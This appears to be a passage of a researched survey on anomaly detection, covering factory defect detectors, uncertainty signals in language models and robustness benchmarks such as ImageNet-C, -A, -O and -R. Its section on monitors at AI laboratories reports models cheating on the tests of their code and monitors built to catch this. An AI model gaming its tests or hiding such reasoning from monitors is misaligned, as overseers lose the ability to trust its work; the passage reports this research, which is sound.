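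The standard test is MVTec AD, a dataset that Paul Bergmann and colleagues at the machine-vision company MVTec published in 2019. It contains 5,354 images of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, including screws, pills and leather. The training images show only good examples, while the 1,725 test images include defects such as scratches, with the faulty areas marked. MVTec AD appeared during the programme's years, but it came from people outside the programme who had a commercial problem to solve.

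*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020), an influential factory detector, has a documented link to the programme. It uses a network already trained on ImageNet and divides each image into a grid of patches. For every position in the grid, it computes the average features of the good products and a covariance matrix. It then scores each patch of a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the average for that position, and the highest patch score becomes the score for the whole image.

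Defard and colleagues wrote that two earlier papers had inspired this score. They cited the 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues that introduced the Mahalanobis detector for its work on adversarial attacks. The other was a 2020 paper in which Oliver Rippel and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to whole images of factory products. Rippel's method is more similar to PaDiM, and *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) describes PaDiM as a pixel-wise extension of it. On MVTec AD, Rippel's method had an AUROC of 95.8%, and the best version of PaDiM reached 97.9%.

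Factory inspection has a link to Lee and colleagues, but probably didn't depend on their work. The statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis published his distance measure in 1936, and it had long been a standard tool for finding outliers. Once networks trained on ImageNet were freely available, someone would probably have applied the measure to the networks' features even without Lee and colleagues.

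PatchCore, which followed a year later, has a weaker connection. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, replaced PaDiM's averages with a memory bank, a store of patch features from good products. For a new image, PatchCore finds the closest stored match for each patch. In its basic form, the anomaly score is the distance for the worst-matched patch:

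$$s(x) = \max_{u \in P(x)} \; \min_{m \in M} \; \lVert u - m \rVert$$

Here $P(x)$ is the set of patch features from the new image and $M$ is the memory bank. Taking the maximum makes the detector sensitive to small defects. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses a version with 784 patches per image. Suppose 783 of them are 0.5 from their closest match and one patch with a scratch is 3.0 from its closest match. The maximum distance is 3.0, but the average is 0.503, barely different from that of a product without defects.

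At 784 patches per image, 250 training images produce nearly 200,000 sets of features, so PatchCore keeps only a small selection, chosen so that every patch it discards is similar to one it keeps. Roth and colleagues found that keeping 1% of the patches lowered the average AUROC on MVTec AD only from 99.1% to 99.0%. Their best result was 99.6%. PatchCore raised 19 false alarms and missed 23 defects at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error.

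Roth and colleagues described PatchCore's task as a form of out-of-distribution detection, but they cited none of the papers that introduced MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector or Outlier Exposure. They built on PaDiM and on SPADE, which, like PatchCore, compares images with stored examples. They replaced the Mahalanobis distance with ordinary Euclidean distance. The programme therefore influenced PatchCore indirectly, through PaDiM.

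Researchers have since returned to the Mahalanobis distance. Ferrari and colleagues added it to PatchCore and tested the result on three sets of images from commercial inspection of pharmaceutical containers. The average AUROC rose from 98.1% to 98.6%. In explaining how the distance came into visual inspection, they credited Rippel's paper and PaDiM but did not mention Lee and colleagues, whose 2018 detector had used it.

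These scores look surprising beside the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 64.8% on ImageNet-OOD, a test set made up almost entirely of new classes. The difference probably comes from the tasks. An ImageNet detector has to accept dogs in any pose or light and still flag an unfamiliar kind of animal. Pictures of good screws from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so almost any visible difference is worth checking. The sensitivity to appearance that made newer detectors unreliable on ordinary photographs therefore helps in finding defects such as scratches.

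#### From research to production lines

*Anomalib* (2022) introduced a software library of many such detectors for research and production. It can export a trained detector to run on a computer at the factory. Intel's *Factory-Ready Edge AI Platform for Anomaly Detection* advertises ARCeye, an inspection system from the company Circulus that uses the library. But Anomalib includes unrelated methods as well as PaDiM and PatchCore, so ARCeye may not run a descendant of the 2018 detector. The advertisement is also weak evidence of how well ARCeye works.

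Other examples are trials. *Quality Inspection of Printed Circuit Board Pin Insertion via Semantic Segmentation* (2026) trained Anomalib's version of PatchCore on 108 images of correctly inserted pins and tested it on images from industry. Intel (2024) described a trial with images of 11 defective lamps and 40 good ones. The model reacted to harmless differences between lamps and needed more training data before it could be used on the production line.

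*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a better documented system, a detector built into the control software of a machine that inspects plastic vials for the pharmaceutical industry. Its neural network compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Because the network was trained only on good vials, it tends to reconstruct defects badly, so the difference between the image and its reconstruction is used as the anomaly score. The acceptance test counted a product as correctly classified if the system got it right in at least 7 of 10 runs. By that measure, the system correctly classified 96.4% of a client's test set of 141 defective and 120 good products. The paper does not report results from routine production.

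That detector draws on GANomaly, a 2018 reconstruction method, and on a later method called DRÆM. Samet Akcay and colleagues developed GANomaly during the same years as the programme's detectors. DRÆM trains on normal images with artificial defects added, which resembles Outlier Exposure's use of sample anomalies but doesn't show that DRÆM was derived from it. The vial inspection system has the same goal as the programme but uses none of its four algorithms.

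The choice of threshold, which AUROC leaves out, matters a great deal in factories. Vision Systems Design's *Next-Gen Machine Vision* describes an inspection system that learns from about 200 images of good products. Engineers still need samples with known defects to set the threshold, because they have to weigh false alarms against missed faults. A threshold may also stop working when conditions change, so distribution shift can affect the detector itself. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that a newer dataset, MVTec AD 2, emphasises this difficulty.

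Commercial services can also shut down while research on the methods continues. Roth developed PatchCore during an internship at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which also sold Amazon Lookout for Vision, a service for finding visual defects. This connection doesn't show that the service used PatchCore. According to AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown*, the service ended on October 31, 2025.

The factory inspection cases described here include no documented production use of the programme's original algorithms. However, the detectors had some lasting influence, because the idea of measuring Mahalanobis distance in a trained network's features survived, and Defard and colleagues traced it partly to the programme.

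### Hospitals and cars

Researchers cited medicine and driving, among other examples, to justify work on anomaly detection. The strongest evidence that a detector is in use would be a regulator's clearance or a manufacturer's technical account that identifies the detector and explains what happens when it raises an alarm.

Version 2.2.0 of Anomalib, a library Intel presents on its developer site, added BMAD, a collection of six datasets from five areas of medicine. Researchers can use them to compare detectors on medical data, but their inclusion in the library doesn't show that a hospital relies on a detector.

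Some work that sounds medical is closer to factory inspection. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) proposes a system that inspects medical products as they are made and does not diagnose patients. One part checks each item for defects. The other tracks the Mahalanobis distance of the network's internal features so that supervisors can oversee the system over its lifetime. This second part is close to the programme's original purpose because it monitors whether the model is still working in familiar conditions.

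These examples don't show whether hospitals or carmakers use the programme's detectors, so the claim that they don't remains unproven for both.

### Language models that signal doubt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a softmax to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, a program can take the highest probability among the answer letters, which is the same calculation as MSP. This can warn of possible errors, the task at which MSP had held up best against newer detectors. But taking the top probability is such an obvious step that its use alone doesn't prove that the idea came from the 2016 paper.

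Free-form answers are harder because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried two ways around this. They had a model propose an answer, then prompted it to judge whether the answer was true and used the probability of "true" as the score. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the probabilities were harder to calibrate.

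Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues took another approach in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They asked a model the same question several times and used a language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

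$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a little-known composer was born, and it words its answer differently each time. Nine answers mean Vienna and one means Prague. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30, which suggests the model is guessing. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.33. If four answers had meant Vienna, three Prague and three Budapest, the semantic entropy would have been 1.09. A program could set a threshold between 0.33 and 1.09 and decline to answer when the entropy exceeds it.

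The method targets arbitrary, made-up answers. If the model has learned a false fact and outputs "Vienna" all ten times, the entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. Generating several answers also takes more computation than reading one probability.

Semantic entropy and MSP both use a model's uncertainty to predict its mistakes, an idea older than the programme. Semantic entropy adds a way to recognise when different words express the same answer. Both language-model papers report experiments, so they are evidence of continued research rather than of use in commercial products.

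More recent work asks why models answer at all when they are unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and giving one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect to score

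$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, so answering pays only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. This shares the programme's goal of having a system hold back when it is likely to be wrong. The proposal changes how tests reward models and doesn't supply a new detector.

### Monitors at AI laboratories

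The closest counterparts to the watchdog of 2022 are the monitors that AI companies build to check what their models do. Two papers from early 2025 describe monitors that look for kinds of harm or misconduct their designers had already identified.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic started from written rules about which kinds of content to allow and which to block. They had language models generate examples of both and used them to train classifiers that check what users send to a model and what the model writes back. Unlike an anomaly detector, these classifiers learn to recognise harm that people have described in advance.

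In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to monitor another model working on programming tasks. The monitor read the other model's written reasoning and actions, looking for signs that it was cheating on the tests of its code. Here too, the researchers specified the kind of misconduct. But a language model can apply a general description to cases its designers did not have in mind, so such a monitor may catch new forms of a known problem without measuring how unusual they are.

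A monitor that flagged everything unusual would also flag legitimate requests, and it could miss harmful ones that resemble many earlier requests. Looking for known harms helps avoid both problems, but designers then have to anticipate the general kind of harm, which anomaly detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

Anthropic has also described a tool, introduced by Alex Tamkin and colleagues in *Clio* (2024), that helps analysts find patterns of use nobody had told it to look for. It summarises conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group for people to examine. This comes closer to the hopes of 2022 than a classifier for known harms does. But the tool doesn't score how far each conversation lies from a model's training data, so it shares mainly a goal with the programme's detectors.

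## ImageNet-C: a test on corrupted images

Hendrycks and Woodside expected the programme's benchmarks to outlast its detectors. ImageNet-C is a benchmark for robustness, not detection.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's evaluation images and wrote programs that damage them in 15 ways:

| Category | Corruptions |
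|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the corruptions imitate flaws that occur in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, bit errors cause impulse noise, and frost forms on a cold lens. Each of the 15 corruptions is applied at five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognisable, so every image has 75 damaged versions. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports 50,000 images per version, which makes 3.75 million in total.

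Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training models on the test's corruptions and asked anyone who did so to disclose it, but they allowed training on any other images. They wanted to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. In 2016, Igor Vasiljevic and colleagues had found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for others. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions, such as rain or mud spattered on the lens, so that researchers could tune their methods without using the test.

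### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would depend heavily on the hard cases. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, the contest winner of 2012. If model $f$ gets a share $E_{s,c}^{f}$ of the images wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

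$$\text{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. Suppose the test had only two corruptions with two severities each, and the models made these errors:

| | No corruption | Brightness, mild | Brightness, severe | Noise, mild | Noise, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
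| AlexNet | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| New model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 84% |

The new model's corruption error is 50/100 = 50% for brightness and 144/160 = 90% for noise, so its mCE is 70%. Cutting the model's error by 10 points at both severities would lower its corruption error by 20 points for brightness but only 12.5 points for noise, because AlexNet makes more errors on noise.

AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a worse model scores above 100%, so an mCE of 70% doesn't mean that the model gets 70% of the images wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet.

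A low mCE can simply reflect a better classifier, since a model that makes fewer errors on clean photographs will usually make fewer on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second measure, relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

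In the example, this gives 30/40 = 75% for brightness and 124/100 = 124% for noise, which average 99.5%. The new model is clearly better than AlexNet, but corruption harms both about equally.

### The first scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost the same pattern in real networks. The table gives some of their results, in per cent. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
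|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The error on clean images nearly halved from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but corruption added slightly more errors for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of work on network design had barely changed robustness. The newer designs were more robust. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones, so the test measures something that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture.

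They also showed that changes in training could lower the score. ResNet-50's mCE fell to 74.5% when they evened out the contrast of its input images. It fell to 69.3% when its training data included photographs repainted in the style of artworks, a technique that Robert Geirhos and colleagues had devised.

### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) achieved a larger gain the same year. The method is a form of data augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of its training images. AugMix applies three random chains of operations to an image, each with one to three simple steps, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. It then blends the three results using random weights and blends that mixture with the original image. Blending adds variety while keeping the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can distort it beyond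 use.

For each training image, the network sees the original and two such blends. An extra term in the training loss penalises disagreement between its three predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda \, \text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{aug1}};\, p_{\text{aug2}})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss for the correct label $y$. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average. It is zero if the predictions are identical, and 0.64 if the network is certain that two versions show a dog and the third shows a cat.

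AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported a lower mCE, 76.7%, for a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error, so the gain is smaller when measured from their result. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, random chains alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the extra loss term reduced it to 11.2%.

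Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues removed from AugMix every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness, so that the network would not be trained on the test's corruptions. In his 2022 thesis, Hendrycks wrote that AugMix had been the best method of its class, but he presented PixMix, a newer technique that uses fractal patterns, as the better all-round choice.

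### Why this test became the standard

Other researchers were already testing networks on damaged images. By 2017, Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam had compared networks with people on noisy and blurred pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues had run similar comparisons. Dogancan Temel and colleagues had built corrupted datasets of traffic signs and household objects. Speech researchers had used noisy test recordings since at least 2000. Someone would therefore have studied the problem without the programme, but the programme led to this benchmark through Dietterich, Hendrycks and a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

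ImageNet-C added a fixed list of corruptions. In his thesis, Hendrycks wrote that the list kept researchers from changing the criteria for success or choosing the corruptions on which their own method did best. The number of corruptions made the test harder to game and weeded out less useful methods. Many networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so researchers could test them without retraining.

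*Devising ML Metrics*, a Center for AI Safety essay that Hendrycks wrote and Woodside helped to draft in 2022, advises benchmark designers to report as few numbers as possible. Researchers can't remember a dozen numbers and are more likely to use a test with a single score. ImageNet-C has one because mCE combines 75 error rates into one figure.

The essay also recommends a test on which current models do badly, because researchers will assume that little is left to do if models already score 90%. ImageNet-C met this criterion too. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues noted that the error of modern models rose from 22% on clean images to 64% on corrupted ones.

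ImageNet-C does less well on the essay's advice to include many sources of variation. According to the essay, a random number generator adds only one dimension, however many examples it produces. The 3.75 million images contain only 15 kinds of damage, since giving every photograph a different fog pattern does not add a new kind. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) objected that the set lacked shifted, rotated and partly hidden objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich had put shifts and rotations in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which measures whether a model keeps changing its answer as an image changes slightly from frame to frame.

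ImageNet-C departs most from the essay's advice to use a standard measure with a clear floor and ceiling. Accuracy was the standard measure for ImageNet, while mCE was new and can exceed 100%. mCE probably succeeded because it was easy to compute, and researchers who disliked it could report accuracy instead.

Finally, the essay advises against frequent updates because they make old and new scores hard to compare. The benchmark changed once, at the start. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) paired ImageNet-C with a dataset of icons, which they replaced with ImageNet-P the following year. Papers from 2026 still use the same 15 corruptions.

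Hendrycks wrote these rules after ImageNet-C had become popular and may have derived some of them from it, so they can't fully explain the benchmark's success.

### Whether robustness to corruption carries over

Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that better scores on ImageNet-C would indicate general gains in robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It distinguished synthetic shifts, made by altering existing images, from natural shifts, in which unaltered images come from a different source.

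Like Hendrycks and Dietterich, they wanted to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They first plotted how well 78 standard models did on ImageNet and on a shifted test set. The fitted curve, $\beta$, predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on ImageNet. Effective robustness is whatever the model achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

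If standard models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 63% on the shifted set, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that gets 65% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness on corrupted images with that on ImageNetV2, a new test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected to reproduce the original. The correlation was only 0.24. Several models withstood corruption far better than their ordinary accuracy predicted but had little or no advantage on ImageNetV2. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

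This is strong evidence against treating mCE as a measure of general robustness. It is weaker evidence against using mCE to measure robustness to blur, noise and bad weather, which ImageNetV2 was not designed to test. Taori and colleagues averaged over 38 corruptions and acknowledged that individual ones might predict natural shifts better. Brightness and Gaussian blur did, although training on these two corruptions brought no substantial benefit. Taori and colleagues also wrote that they did not want their results to discourage research on common corruptions.

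In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked whether progress carried over even to other synthetic corruptions. They suspected that AugMix and similar methods worked partly because the altered training images looked like the test images. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces something like motion blur, though no step blurs the image. Removing the test's own operations from training, as Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues had done, would not prevent this resemblance.

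To measure the resemblance, they used a network's features to represent what each alteration does to an image. With $f(a)$ for the effect of one altered training sample $a$ and $\bar f(c)$ for the average effect of corruption $c$, they computed the distance to the nearest sample:

$$d = \min_{a} \lVert f(a) - \bar f(c) \rVert$$

They used the nearest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from a few similar examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of that noise. Across 512 combinations of operations, a shorter distance tended to go with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

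Mintun and colleagues then designed 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty for a standard network about the same. They called the new set ImageNet-C̄, with a bar over the C. The table shows a ResNet-50's average error on both sets, as a percentage that is not divided by AlexNet's error. Patch Gaussian adds noise to part of each training image, and DeepAugment alters images by running them through a distorted network.

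| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over standard, C | Gain over standard, C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Mintun and colleagues concluded that results on one set of corruptions are not enough, and that researchers should hold back a second, dissimilar set. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied are too similar to the original 15 to be that second set.

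The main reply to Taori and colleagues was *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020). They built four datasets of real-world shifts, including ImageNet-R, the test on paintings and other renditions, and found that gains on artificial benchmarks can carry over to real-world shifts. Data augmentation helped with changes in texture and fine image detail but not with some other changes, such as where photographs were taken, and no method they tried helped with everything. Taori and colleagues confirmed part of this with their own measure, finding that DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

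Mintun and colleagues suggested that both groups could be right because they had used different datasets. Training on synthetic corruptions should help with natural changes that look similar, but not with others. Mintun and colleagues had not tested this on natural images, but it fits the results. If so, a good ImageNet-C score is useful for predicting how a model will handle images from an outdoor camera that gets wet or dirty, but much less useful for predicting how it will perform in another country.

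### Use in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-C is still widely used. In March 2026, Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR 2019 Paper* (2026) ranked the benchmark's paper sixth among the 2019 papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The 2016 detection paper appeared at ICLR two years earlier, so the ranking does not include it.

ImageNet-C's original purpose has become harder to fulfil. Models once learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but many now learn from enormous collections of web images, which include blurred and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are therefore no longer unfamiliar. They easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a collection of web images. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, ImageNet-C scored about 40 when compared with LAION, and their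 replacement scored about 70.

Their replacement, LAION-C, has six stranger distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another splits it into bent vertical lines. Good models' scores levelled off on a simplified version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad categories, but still differed on LAION-C. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory and found that the best models matched or beat the best person on LAION-C.

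The levelling off is weaker evidence than the overlap with training data, because choosing among 16 categories is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. On the full set, strong models still differ. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced an image model from Meta and compared it with other large models after training a simple classifier on top of each. DINOv3 had the lowest ImageNet-C error at 19.6, followed by PEcore at 22.7 and SigLIP 2 at 30.0, though all three were between 88% and 90% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. These errors may not be comparable with the 2019 scores, because not all papers divide by AlexNet's error.

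Other models still score far below the maximum. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, can classify photographs without further training. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), its accuracy on ImageNet-C averaged 25.7%, and the paper's new method raised this to 26.3%. Such methods adjust a model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. Researchers now commonly use ImageNet-C to test them, and *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) lists it and two smaller versions as standard benchmarks for these methods.

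Papers still use the same corruptions but score the results differently. *From Inference to Adaptation* reports plain accuracy at the highest severity only. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering a model's internal features, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), on combining several models, computes mCE over 19 corruptions, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich meant for tuning. Readers can therefore compare methods within each paper but often not between papers, which was one of the problems the benchmark was meant to solve.

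Researchers have also adapted the design to other tasks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes corruption robustness as a major research focus, with benchmarks for several vision tasks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE formula to models that answer questions about images, using 49 corruptions and a different reference model. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters, uses VGG16-BN instead of AlexNet as the reference. The best of its nine networks, ConvNeXt, had an mCE of 0.75, where the reference scores 1. MnasNet scored 1.85, although it read more than 97% of the uncorrupted characters correctly.

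## ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A: tests on renditions and hard natural images

ImageNet-C consists of photographs that a program has damaged. Hendrycks also helped build three tests from unaltered images. ImageNet-A (2019) contains photographs of familiar objects that a standard network misclassifies. ImageNet-O, from the same paper, shows things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it tests anomaly detection. ImageNet-R (2020) contains paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of familiar objects.

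### ImageNet-A: photographs that fooled a ResNet

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues suspected that ImageNet made classifiers look better than they were. Its photographs tend to be clear close-ups, and a network can often identify an object from its surroundings, such as a cow from a green pasture. The researchers wanted photographs on which such shortcuts fail.

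To build ImageNet-A, researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes that people can easily tell apart and downloaded pictures of them from iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each picture. The researchers discarded a picture if the networks got any crop right or either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To keep the mistakes varied, they shortlisted at most 15 pictures for any one confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked out clear pictures that showed only one class.

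The selection process kept few pictures. For example, the networks' filter reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and the students chose 80. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimated that their students could identify about 90% of them.

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs in these classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% right, as did DenseNet-121, which had played no part in selecting the images. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and they labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

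The usual methods, data augmentation and more training data, improved accuracy on ImageNet-A only a little. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.8%, and the best augmentation method, which pastes part of one image into another, raised it to 7.3%. Pretraining on about 14 million labelled images raised it to 11.4%. Training on four-fifths of ImageNet-A gave no clear improvement on the remaining fifth. Newer network designs helped more, and the best model in the paper, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached 28.2%.

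### ImageNet-O: anomalies that look familiar to the network

To build ImageNet-O, the same team took the larger collection that ImageNet comes from and removed ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept the remaining images that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet class with high confidence, then selected clear ones by hand. They were therefore trying to defeat the MSP detector. One of the 2,000 images shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops.

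The detector has to separate these images from the 10,000 ordinary test photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. Since one image in six is an anomaly, random flagging gives an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 16.7%. MSP scored 16.2% with a ResNet-50 and 24.8% with DeiT-base.

The researchers tried three other detectors on these images, which were chosen to defeat MSP, and none brought a substantial gain. Max-Logit did slightly worse than MSP across more than ten models, but it relies on much the same information, so the choice of images put it at some disadvantage too. They left out ODIN because it needs tuning on anomalies, and Outlier Exposure because its inventors, including Hendrycks, had been unable to make it work on full-size ImageNet images. That is a serious limitation for a method whose published successes came from much smaller pictures.

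### ImageNet-R: paintings, toys and origami

ImageNet's creators told annotators to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* collected renditions like these instead. Hendrycks, Dorundo and their colleagues searched Flickr, their main source, for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", which paired an object with one of about 15 kinds of rendition, including graffiti, embroidery, tattoos and video games. Paid annotators picked out the images that matched, and graduate students checked the labels. The team added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, a test that Haohan Wang and colleagues had published in 2019.

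ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 classes. Some ImageNet classes were unsuitable because they have few renditions (there are fewer of radiators than of strawberries). Others were unsuitable because nobody could label their renditions reliably; for example, a cartoon of a Norwich terrier looks much like one of a Norfolk terrier.

People recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, but networks make more errors on renditions. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of normal photographs in these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. This fits the texture-bias hypothesis of Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who had argued that networks rely on surface texture where people use shape. An embroidered dog, for example, has a dog's shape but the texture of thread instead of fur.

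### Four proposals for making models robust

The team used ImageNet-R and the paper's three other datasets to compare proposals from earlier research. The proposals were larger models, self-attention (components that relate distant parts of an image), varied data augmentation and pretraining on more data.

The other three datasets isolate different changes. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that were blurred when they were taken. DeepFashion Remixed varies how large, hidden or zoomed-in an item of clothing is. In StreetView StoreFronts, the task is to identify the type of business in a Google Street View picture, and the test sets change only the year, the camera or the country.

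The table gives the paper's own verdicts, which it calls highly simplified. "No" means the researchers found no evidence of a marked improvement, or found evidence against one.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothing | Storefronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Self-attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| Varied augmentation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
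| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |

No row of the table contains only "yes". On the storefront images, a change of year or camera hardly affected the error rate, but a ResNet-50 trained on images from North America misclassified 27.2% of images from there and 56.7% of those from France. AugMix reduced the error rate on the French images only to 55.4%. Google let the team keep each copy of the data for just 30 days, so they tested only augmentation on it.

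Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, lowered ResNet-50's error on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, and the same combination did best on the blurred photographs. Hendrycks and his colleagues took the gain on renditions as support for the texture-bias hypothesis.

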